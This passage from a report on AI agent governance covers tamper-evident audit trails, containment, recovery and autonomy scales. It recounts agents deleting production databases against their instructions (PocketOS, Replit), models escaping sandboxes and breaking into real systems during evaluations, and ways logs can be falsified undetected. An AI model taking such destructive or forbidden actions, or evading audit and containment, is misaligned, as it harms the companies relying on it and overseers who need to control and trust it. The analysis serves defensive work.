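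The culprit can then replace 367 with 167, which makes the whole chain consistent again. An auditor can detect the change only by comparing 167 with a copy of the original final hash kept somewhere else. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the chain ends at 586 and every remaining link is correct.

Another weakness of the toy function is that it adds the numbers together, so raising the amount by one and lowering the supervisor's number by one leaves the hash unchanged. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

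### What signatures add

To sign an entry, software combines it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Someone who can edit the refund log without the private key could recalculate 986 and 167, but couldn't sign the new entries. A signature also ties each entry to whoever holds the key.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection from weakest to strongest as none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signing protects less when the company under audit holds the key, because the company can rewrite the log and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, noting that the auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

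The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, lets a company copy the hash to a public log or to storage that blocks changes. Once the value 367 is stored where the company cannot change it, nobody can alter or remove the three refund entries without detection. Later entries can still be altered or removed undetected until the next hash is copied. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred events at a time had no signed checkpoint covering them.

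### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes and signatures can show that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the record was true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and making aider's software falsify the record during the run. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the software left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

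Records can also be misleading without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the software rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set. Across all 365 unaltered records checked, only 33 were misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. However, nothing inside a record showed whether it was misleading.

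Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human panels, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers made the changes hard to spot on purpose, so cruder tampering might be easier to detect.

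They then kept a separate ledger, outside the agent's software, of the programs that ran and the messages between the software and the model. Fixed rules compared this ledger with the agent's record to find both omissions and inventions. On one set of runs, with the rules settled in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Simply giving the ledger to the model readers barely changed how often they identified what had gone wrong in a run.

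Zhao gives a proof that explains these results. Suppose that in one version of a month the agent sent only approved emails, and in another it also sent one without approval, which its software left out of the log. The signed log is identical in both versions, so no honest method can conclude from the log alone that every email had approval. An independent record, such as a mail gateway's, can distinguish the two. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, while the gateway lists four. The fourth is still hard to interpret, because the agent may have sent it outside its usual software, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

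For refunds, the payment provider's statement could serve as the independent record. It would have to cover every way money can leave, because comparing the two records can't reveal an action that bypasses both.

A model's stated reason has a similar problem. Suppose the refund agent writes that it paid $450 because the customer had returned the item. A signature can show that nobody has changed this sentence since the software signed it, and the warehouse's records can show whether the item came back. Neither can show that the return was why the model paid, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows. Dai and colleagues don't count an agent's own words as corroboration, but the models that read the records often did, overstating the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

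People's reasons are no easier to recover from an audit trail than an agent's. A record can show that a supervisor approved $50 on order 815, but not that the supervisor read the request.

### What current software keeps

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a different company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave partial credit to the other. No human checked this particular finding.

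Nian and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running the agents. The program reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

That total is a poor measure of auditability. A project can have many security weaknesses such as unchecked input and still keep good records. Nian and colleagues treat the findings only as a sign that the harder requirements of auditing probably go unmet. The count may also include many false alarms. When the team ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but only 134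 of their 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier.

### The cost of a dependable record

Nian and colleagues also measured Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, and writes a signed and hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Members of the same research group built Aegis, Agent Audit and a third tool that the paper uses to recover lost information, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the case.

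Calculating the hash for an audit record takes far less time than making sure the record survives a crash. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds controls on tool calls into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for its hash-chained audit step. Shaw cites a prototype that handled 27,193 requests a second when it buffered records in memory, but about 242 when it forced each one to disk before answering.

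The delay helps prevent records from being lost without a trace. Suppose a policy engine allows a refund, the agent pays it, and the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After the restart the chain is shorter but still verifies, so an auditor finds no record of the refund and no sign of a gap. Shaw tested a policy engine called Oathpost that avoids this by saving each decision before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error.

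Shaw sent the engine 155,946 requests over 70 runs, most of which included a deliberate fault such as a crash, a frozen database or a full disk. Every decision that reached the requesting program appeared in the chain exactly once. To confirm that the test could detect losses, Shaw then let the database report entries as saved before they had reached the disk. Crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, yet every chain still passed verification.

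Saving the decision first can create the opposite discrepancy, in which the trail shows permission for an action that never happened. This happens when the requesting program gets no answer in time and is set to refuse the action. In 287 cases the engine recorded a decision but the program received no answer, and another 4,548 answers came after the program's two-second limit. An auditor needs a separate entry for the result before concluding that a refund went out. Oathpost's default setting lets the action go ahead and records that it ran without a decision, so a company that wants a strict guarantee has to change the default.

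On one laptop, a single customer's chain typically handled 58.5 decisions a second before the slowest 1% took more than half a second. A company whose agents take a million actions a day averages about 12 a second, which would fit within that limit if the work were spread fairly evenly, but busy periods could exceed it. The limit arises because each entry in a chain has to wait for the one before it. Separate chains don't have to wait for each other, and four of them together handled about three times as many decisions as one.

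### Recovering responsibility without logs

Sometimes the only surviving record of a group of agents' work is the text they produced, perhaps because somebody pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to work out which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with a register of the keys measures how well each stretch of text matches each key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

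In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, using transcripts of failed tasks with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level attribution was correct only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, although the comparison methods were correct at most 4.2% of the time.

The method has to be in place before the text is written, and it assumes that every agent cooperates. It also identifies only which agent wrote the text. If one agent wrote the summary of a refund and another made the payment, the method can identify only the first from the summary. Nian and colleagues accept that the method can't check policies or repair altered records, and they say it doesn't replace good logging.

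### Trace formats

Companies that run several agent products need their records in a common format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software. It represents a run as a trace, made up of timed operations called spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool, and fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens used.

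The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that one release renamed the field for the model's provider and a later one added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. As of May 2026 the conventions were officially in development, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, advises companies to adopt them but keep track of versions. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing tools should keep producing the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. Two products can therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss the other product's records.

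A trace in this format isn't yet an audit trail. The required and recommended fields for invoking an agent cover its operation and performance, but not who approved an action, what authority the agent was delegated or whether policy allowed the action. A company can add its own fields for these, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that matter most for choosing the sample. Sampling is fine for measuring response times, but it could discard the record of a disputed refund.

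### Trails that cross organisations

When an agent uses another company's service, each company usually holds only part of the trail. Nian and colleagues consider how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing everything to be an open problem. A shared identifier on each request would at least let the companies match their entries. Each could also share the latest hash of its own chain with the others, so that it couldn't rewrite its part undetected after a dispute began.

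Having several record-keepers can help, because another company's record is harder for the operator to alter. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the outside ledger exactly. Such a copy is useful only if the auditor can get it. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. It's better to ask before signing a contract.

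### Privacy, secrets and storage

A full record of an agent's work can be as sensitive as the data the agent handles. If an agent prepares quarterly reports, its audit trail might contain customer records, confidential figures and any password that passed through a tool call. More people may also have access to the log than to the original database. OpenTelemetry therefore leaves out the messages sent to the model unless a company opts in, which protects privacy but also omits material an auditor might need.

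A company can often store less data and still answer an auditor's questions. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields that the rule requires, with limits on access and retention. To check whether an approved attachment was the one sent, an auditor can compare hashes without seeing the document. But a plain hash protects only values that are hard to guess. Someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so short values also need a secret random number mixed in. Passwords and access tokens should stay out of the log altogether, since an identifier for the credential is enough to show which one the agent used.

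Deletion is awkward because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the software encrypts the sensitive contents, and each entry's hash covers a digest of those contents instead of the encrypted data. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what it was. But the auditor can no longer check the erased text to find out, for example, whether the agent disclosed a customer's address. Nian and colleagues suggest similar techniques but haven't established which of them keep enough detail for an audit.

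An audit trail's size depends heavily on how the software saves the model's input. The input grows with each step the agent takes, so saving all of it every time stores the early parts repeatedly. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final input is 200,000 tokens long, but the saved inputs total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. Saving each addition once would take about a fiftieth of the space. When the software replaces older text with a summary, it should save the summary too, because an auditor may need to know whether a rule was still in the model's input when the agent broke it.

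## Containment and recovery

An audit trail may show which agent deleted a database, but it can't restore the data. When a harmful action gets past every check, containment has to limit the damage and recovery has to repair it. Both had gaps in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments.

### The PocketOS deletion

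Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on Saturday 25 April, a day after it happened and before he got his data back. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its version three days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's programming interface (API) a single command, volumeDelete,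 with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

The agent's written instructions prohibited running destructive commands that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this reply a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them.

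Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't, so each one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. According to Abdelwahab, tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but PocketOS had one that covered its whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to choose. Crane still has a point, because limiting a token to one environment doesn't limit it to one kind of operation. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

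They also differ on the backups. Crane believed the recent ones were lost with the volume, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

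Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that this took 30 minutes. They were counting from when they got in touch directly. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS waited about two days for its data. The 30 hours in many news reports is how long the crisis had lasted when Crane wrote his post.

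Some secondary reports are out of date or wrong. Leib places the deletion on Saturday, but Crane's post places it on Friday. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". However, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back. Neither PocketOS nor Railway published a check of the restored records, but there's no sign of a permanent loss.

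The table shows where another control could have broken the chain.

| Step | What was in place | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides to delete a volume | Instructions in the prompt | A rule outside the model that holds deletions for approval |
| Agent finds a token | Token in a file the agent could read | A sandbox without that file, and tokens stored elsewhere |
| Token permits the deletion | Access to the whole account | A token that can only change domains |
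| Request reaches Railway | No network limit that Crane mentions | A filter that blocks Railway's API or this command |
| Staging task affects production | Both within reach of one token | Separate accounts, with no production token on the machine |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | A 48-hour delay in the dashboard but not the API | The same delay in the API |
| PocketOS can't find a recent backup | Backups that vanished from view with the volume | A copy under separate credentials |

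The 48-hour delay would have been long enough, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. Railway has since added the delay to its API. It is less certain that the earlier controls would have worked, because an agent that fails to find one token may look for another.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

Many sandboxes are containers. Containers use operating system features to separate a group of processes and files from the rest of the machine (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *Planarian*, 2026). A sandbox that contained only the files for the task would have hidden the PocketOS token. Crane doesn't say where in his files the token was, so it's unclear whether a sandbox that contained the whole project would also have hidden it.

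Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is usually harder to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. Anthropic later moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation.

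Isolation makes an agent less useful whenever a task needs something outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a reviewer's decision, mostly because they would have gone beyond the sandbox. Somebody also has to keep the right programs and files inside it, and the agent can still delete those files, including the only copy of a report.

Network limits restrict where programs in the sandbox can connect, usually with an allowlist that blocks every address not on it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a firewall around the agents that work on code repositories in its Agentic Workflows product. An allowlist stops an agent from sending files to an attacker's server or reaching a service that its task doesn't involve.

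An allowlist of addresses works less well when a service uses one address for everything. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume went to the general address of Railway's API, which also handles harmless requests. If an agent needs that address to check on a service, a filter has to read the contents of each request to distinguish a check from a deletion. Such a filter is harder to write and may fail when the provider changes its commands. Even a simple allowlist needs regular updates, because coding agents often need a new software package or documentation site.

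Credentials need separate protection because a stolen token also works outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers point out that if a credential never enters the sandbox, neither an attacker nor the model can steal it from there. For code repositories, Anthropic has the software that sets up the sandbox use the token to download the code and configure the connection, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. For other tools, Anthropic keeps the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy uses them to make calls for the agent.

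Anthropic considers this safer than relying on least privilege alone, because a narrow token is safe only if its designers have correctly guessed what a model could do with it. But a proxy only prevents token theft. If it forwards every command, an agent can delete a volume as easily as if it held the token, so the proxy also needs rules about which commands to forward. It is also another service to maintain, and its access to all the tokens makes it an attractive target.

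Short expiry times help with forgotten credentials. The PocketOS token was long-lived and stored on disk. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may use. An hour-long token left in a file would probably have expired before the agent found it, but a token with one minute left still allows a nine-second deletion. Short-lived tokens also have to be renewed, and a long task can fail if renewal fails.

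### Separating tests from production

Keeping test and production systems separate lets an agent make mistakes on data that doesn't matter. Their credentials have to be separate too, or an agent working in one system can act on the other, as happened at PocketOS.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by a developer who writes as alexeyondata, describes how a coding agent deleted a platform holding two and a half years of students' coursework in February 2026. The developer had put a new website on the same infrastructure as the platform. The agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping the two apart, but sharing saved about $5 to $10 a month. Both projects used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file that lists what exists. The developer had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything. While cleaning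 up the duplicates, the agent replaced the current file with the old one, which it had unpacked from an archive. It then ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the course platform, its database and the network around them.

A separate list and account for the new site would have prevented that command from affecting the platform. A bigger company usually has to pay more than $10 a month for this separation, because a realistic test system needs its own servers and credentials, as well as data that resembles the real data without exposing customers. Test copies also drift from production, so a change that works in one can fail in the other.

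Replit had learned the same lesson seven months earlier, in July 2025, when its coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, despite an instruction to make no changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. Landes, in *'I Violated Every Principle'*, cites "similar incidents at Replit and SaaStr" as evidence of systemic failure, but these were the same incident. Crane also lists earlier accidents with Cursor and sees a clear pattern. Such lists show what can go wrong, but nobody can work out how often it does without knowing how many runs ended safely.

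### Caps on spending and time

Circuit breakers limit the damage from an agent that fails to stop by capping its spending, running time or number of tool calls. GitHub, for example, filters its agents' calls partly by volume.

A spending cap for each agent isn't enough if agents can start other agents. With a cap of $20 each, a main agent and 49 subagents can spend $1,000, so the whole group needs a shared budget. The software also has to reserve money from that budget before each purchase. Otherwise, ten agents that check the budget at the same time could all try to spend the same last $20.

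Caps would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent did the damage with a single cheap request. They can also stop a task halfway, and a cap high enough for the longest legitimate job lets a faulty agent run just as long. Companies have to revise caps when prices change or a new model takes longer to do the same work.

### Staging and undoing changes

Staging a change means writing it somewhere harmless before applying it. GitHub's agents can read a repository but can't change it. They save their proposed changes as files, and a separate job with its own limited permissions checks and applies them. Similarly, an agent raising prices for 1,000 customers could write the new prices to a list for somebody to check before any customer was affected.

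This adds a delay and makes some tasks awkward. An agent can't easily test a change that depends on an earlier one until the earlier one has taken effect. The check also has the weaknesses of any other approval.

If the agent changes the prices directly and a circuit breaker stops it after 600 changes, the company could restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole database from before the task. But this would also erase any bookings customers had made since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) showed the same problem in text files that somebody else had edited after an agent. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but removed the later edits. A method that merged the two versions kept later edits in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping ones unresolved.

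Alternatively, the company could reverse only the agent's changes with compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. The software pairs each step with another that counteracts it, and if the task fails, it runs the counteracting steps in reverse order.

Applying the opposite change may not undo an action. A 5% rise takes a price from $100 to $105, but a 5% cut then takes it to $99.75. The software should therefore save the old price and restore it. Before doing so, it should check that the price is still $105, because restoring $100 would erase any new price a salesperson may have agreed in the meantime.

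Planarian, the system built by Guo and colleagues, automates this for databases. It places a proxy between the agent and the database and turns each change into three steps, which take effect together or not at all:

1. Save the current values that the change might affect.
2. Make the change.
3. Record which rows it affected.

To undo the change, Planarian restores the saved values and deletes any rows that the agent added. It doesn't run a request if it can't determine how to reverse it. It also takes snapshots of the files and processes in the agent's sandbox, so that a company can restore the sandbox and the database to the same point in time. If the company restored only the database, a report that the agent had written in the sandbox would describe changes that no longer existed.

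This added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks. But the prototype's proxy covers only SQL databases, and its guarantee of consistency assumes nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. That is reasonable for an agent's private workspace but not for a live price list. Refusing every irreversible request would also rule out many useful tasks, such as answering customers' emails.

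Restoring an agent's state can create new harm. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding. The remedy is to store a record of outside actions where the restore won't overwrite it. Each payment can also carry a unique number, so that the payment provider recognises a repeated request.

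Few agent systems seem to offer much support for recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. Some of those correct only the agent's memory or workflow, and methods for undoing an outside action, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. In alexeyondata's case, the database's automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. The developer paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), adding about 10% to the cloud bill. AWS found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored the data after 24 hours, including 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

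Both alexeyondata and PocketOS got their data back because the provider held a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Neither had arranged this, and customers shouldn't rely on it. Another customer asked for the same recovery after deleting tables inside a database, in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the PocketOS case was different because the agent had deleted the volume itself, which Railway's safeguards cover. For the same reason, Railway's new 48-hour delay may not help when an agent empties a database but leaves the volume in place.

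A company can keep its own backup copy in a separate account and give agents no credentials for it, or at most permission to add new backups. Many storage services can also keep old versions of a file or block its deletion until a set date. These protections add storage costs and can hinder legitimate deletions, such as those a customer requests. A setting that the agent can switch off offers much less protection. Alexeyondata turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that an explicit command can still disable it.

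The interval between backups determines how much work a company can lose. If a company makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the backup is 21 hours out of date. Continuous archiving prevents most of this loss by recording each change as it happens. Railway offers it for PostgreSQL databases and stores the archive separately from the volume. When Railway restores a backup, it keeps the old volume but removes any newer backups, so a company that chooses the wrong date could lose its best copy.

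Nobody can be sure that a backup works until they restore it. Alexeyondata now does this every night. About an hour after the automatic backup, a program creates a database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table to check that the data is readable. This check can miss damage elsewhere, but it would catch an empty or unreadable backup. The program then stops the restored database and keeps it for a day as a spare, so the developer pays mainly for storage.

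A failed backup may also explain how *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, lost the finished edit of its second season. In October 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation blamed human error and a failed backup, and found that no AI was involved. The story is therefore poor evidence about agents. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

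### What nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state. Whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

The deletions at PocketOS and on alexeyondata's platform did not meet the second condition, because only the provider's staff could reach the surviving copies. An agent or a policy engine should therefore have treated those deletions as irreversible, even though the data was eventually recovered.

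Disclosures fail the third condition. If an agent emails confidential figures to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget them. Changing a leaked password limits the harm, but the company has no similar fix for a customer's leaked medical history. Some payments can be recovered. The company may get $500 back from a supplier it paid by mistake, possibly after paying a fee or waiting weeks, but it won't get the money back from a thief.

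Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 servers. They classed 333 as read-only and put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class, which also includes tools that deliver content to outsiders. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, mostly because Sufi rated the other tools as less reversible. The count gives each tool equal weight, however often agents use it. In Anthropic's sample of real use, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

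Asking people to approve only actions that are hard to undo may not reduce approval fatigue. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Their system was stricter in some cases because it treated sending data out as irreversible once the agent had read something. It might ask less often than the simpler rule on a different set of tasks.

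Some irreversible actions become reversible if the software waits before carrying them out. An email can sit in an outbox for ten minutes, and a payment can wait until the end of the day, much as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Tasks that need an immediate reply can't be delayed, so they must rely on prevention alone.

### Testing the containment

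Containment can fail because of a wrong setting that nobody has checked. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model breaks into a machine in a fictional scenario to retrieve secret text. The prompts for one set of exercises stated that the model had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Neither company knew, and models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

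Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of its sandbox escape prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents but missed some runs that had internet access. After identifying those runs in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it added in its September assessment. The earliest break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so these figures don't give a failure rate for the sandboxes.

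In July, Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and misread evidence that their targets were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox can connect only to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should be told in its prompt not to use the internet, rather than that it can't. If it has been told that it can't and then finds an open connection,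 it may conclude that everything it reaches is part of the exercise.

A company with ordinary business agents could run a simpler test. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox could try to open an outside website, read a file it shouldn't have access to and delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials. The agent would start only if all three attempts failed. The script checks only the routes its author thought of, so it is worth having a model search for others from time to time. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

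## Matching controls to the level of autonomy

A company that gave every agent a sandbox, a reviewer model, a signed audit trail and nightly restore tests would spend much of its effort on agents that can do little harm. The usual alternative is to sort agents by how freely they act and put stronger controls on the freer ones. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a scale for doing this on 26 May.

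| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data sources and show results only to the user who asked | Use the answer | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic functional and security tests |
| 2. Advise | Draft or recommend, still with read-only access | Review every output and carry out the action themselves | Level 1 controls, tests of accuracy and quality, training on how far to rely on the agent |
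| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages, change settings | Approve every action | Strong security testing, approval workflows with audit trails, incident procedures for that agent |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set guardrails | Review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, fast rollback, circuit breakers, a clear owner |

Gartner sells advice on this subject, and its announcement includes no test of whether companies that use the scale have fewer accidents. Most of the controls are sensible, but the order of the top two levels is questionable because it depends on an agent being safer when a person approves each action. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer model blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it moved many of its users from level 3 to something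 close to level 4 on Gartner's scale, and for shell commands that may well have made them safer.

Gartner warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure and create a false sense of safety. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one step that a policy can call for, so the policy has to settle when to ask, what to show the approver and what the approval permits. An agent under an attacker's influence might reach the approval request through steps that each look harmless, so the approver needs to see the earlier steps as well as the last one.

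### Rating access separately

Gartner says failures are most likely when a company confuses an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. Gartner somewhat blurs this distinction in its own autonomy levels, because it defines the first two partly by read-only access, and it recommends "lightweight" controls for level 1.

Controls should depend on the harm an agent can do as well as its level of autonomy. Suppose one agent answers managers' questions from the company's personnel files, including medical notes. It can't change anything, so it belongs at level 1. Another agent, at level 4, reorders printer paper from a single supplier, up to $100 a month, without asking anyone. A company that chose controls by level alone would build rollback and continuous monitoring for the paper agent and run only basic tests on the agent that reads medical notes. But the paper agent can waste at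 most $100 a month, while a leak of medical notes can't be undone.

It seems better to give each agent two ratings, one for how sensitive the data it can read is and one for what it can change and how hard those changes are to reverse. The first rating should determine limits on what the agent can read, rules against leaks and records of every file it opens. The second should mostly determine approval, rollback and circuit breakers.

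Read-only access also needs checking. If the personnel agent can fetch web pages, it can leak data through its requests and so affect the outside world. It can also do so if another agent automatically acts on its answers. In both cases, the company should rate the autonomy of the whole system rather than the agent alone.

### A refund agent on the scale

Cheng and colleagues propose a similar four-stage progression, from assisted agents to "governed autonomy". They argue that demonstrated reliability should determine when an agent advances, and that people should keep authorising high-risk or low-confidence actions even at the later stages. They illustrate the idea with a customer-service email agent, which they did not deploy or test.

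The table applies the same principle to a refund agent, using Gartner's scale. In this invented example, the company receives about 200 small refund requests a day, averaging $30, and a few large ones.

| Level | What the agent may do | Who reviews it | What earns promotion | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Find the order, the delivery record and the relevant refund rule | The employee handling the request | It finds the right records in a checked sample and never shows another customer's data | A data leak, which suspends the agent |
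| 2. Advise | Recommend a decision and draft the reply | The same employee, who decides and pays | Its recommendations match decisions that staff made without seeing them | Accuracy falls, or staff start copying its errors |
| 3. Act with approval | Pay a refund after approval | A supervisor, who also sees the customer's earlier refunds | A second check of approved refunds finds few errors, and payment limits and recovery pass their tests | Payments differ from what the supervisor approved |
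| 4. Act autonomously | Pay refunds of up to $50 alone, within daily limits | Staff who check exceptions, a weekly sample and the payment provider's statement | None | Too many errors in the sample, any refund without a matching order, or an attempt to get around a limit |

If reviewers see the agent's recommendation before deciding, their agreement with it is poor evidence for promoting the agent. People tend to over-rely on automated advice, a habit known as automation bias. At level 2, the company could therefore hide the recommendation for some requests and compare it with the employee's decision afterwards. At level 3, a high approval rate is weak evidence for the same reason, so someone other than the original reviewer should recheck a random sample. Both checks should include refusals, because a wrongly refused refund costs the company nothing at the time and won't show up in the payment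 records.

How many cases are enough depends on the error rate the company can accept. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

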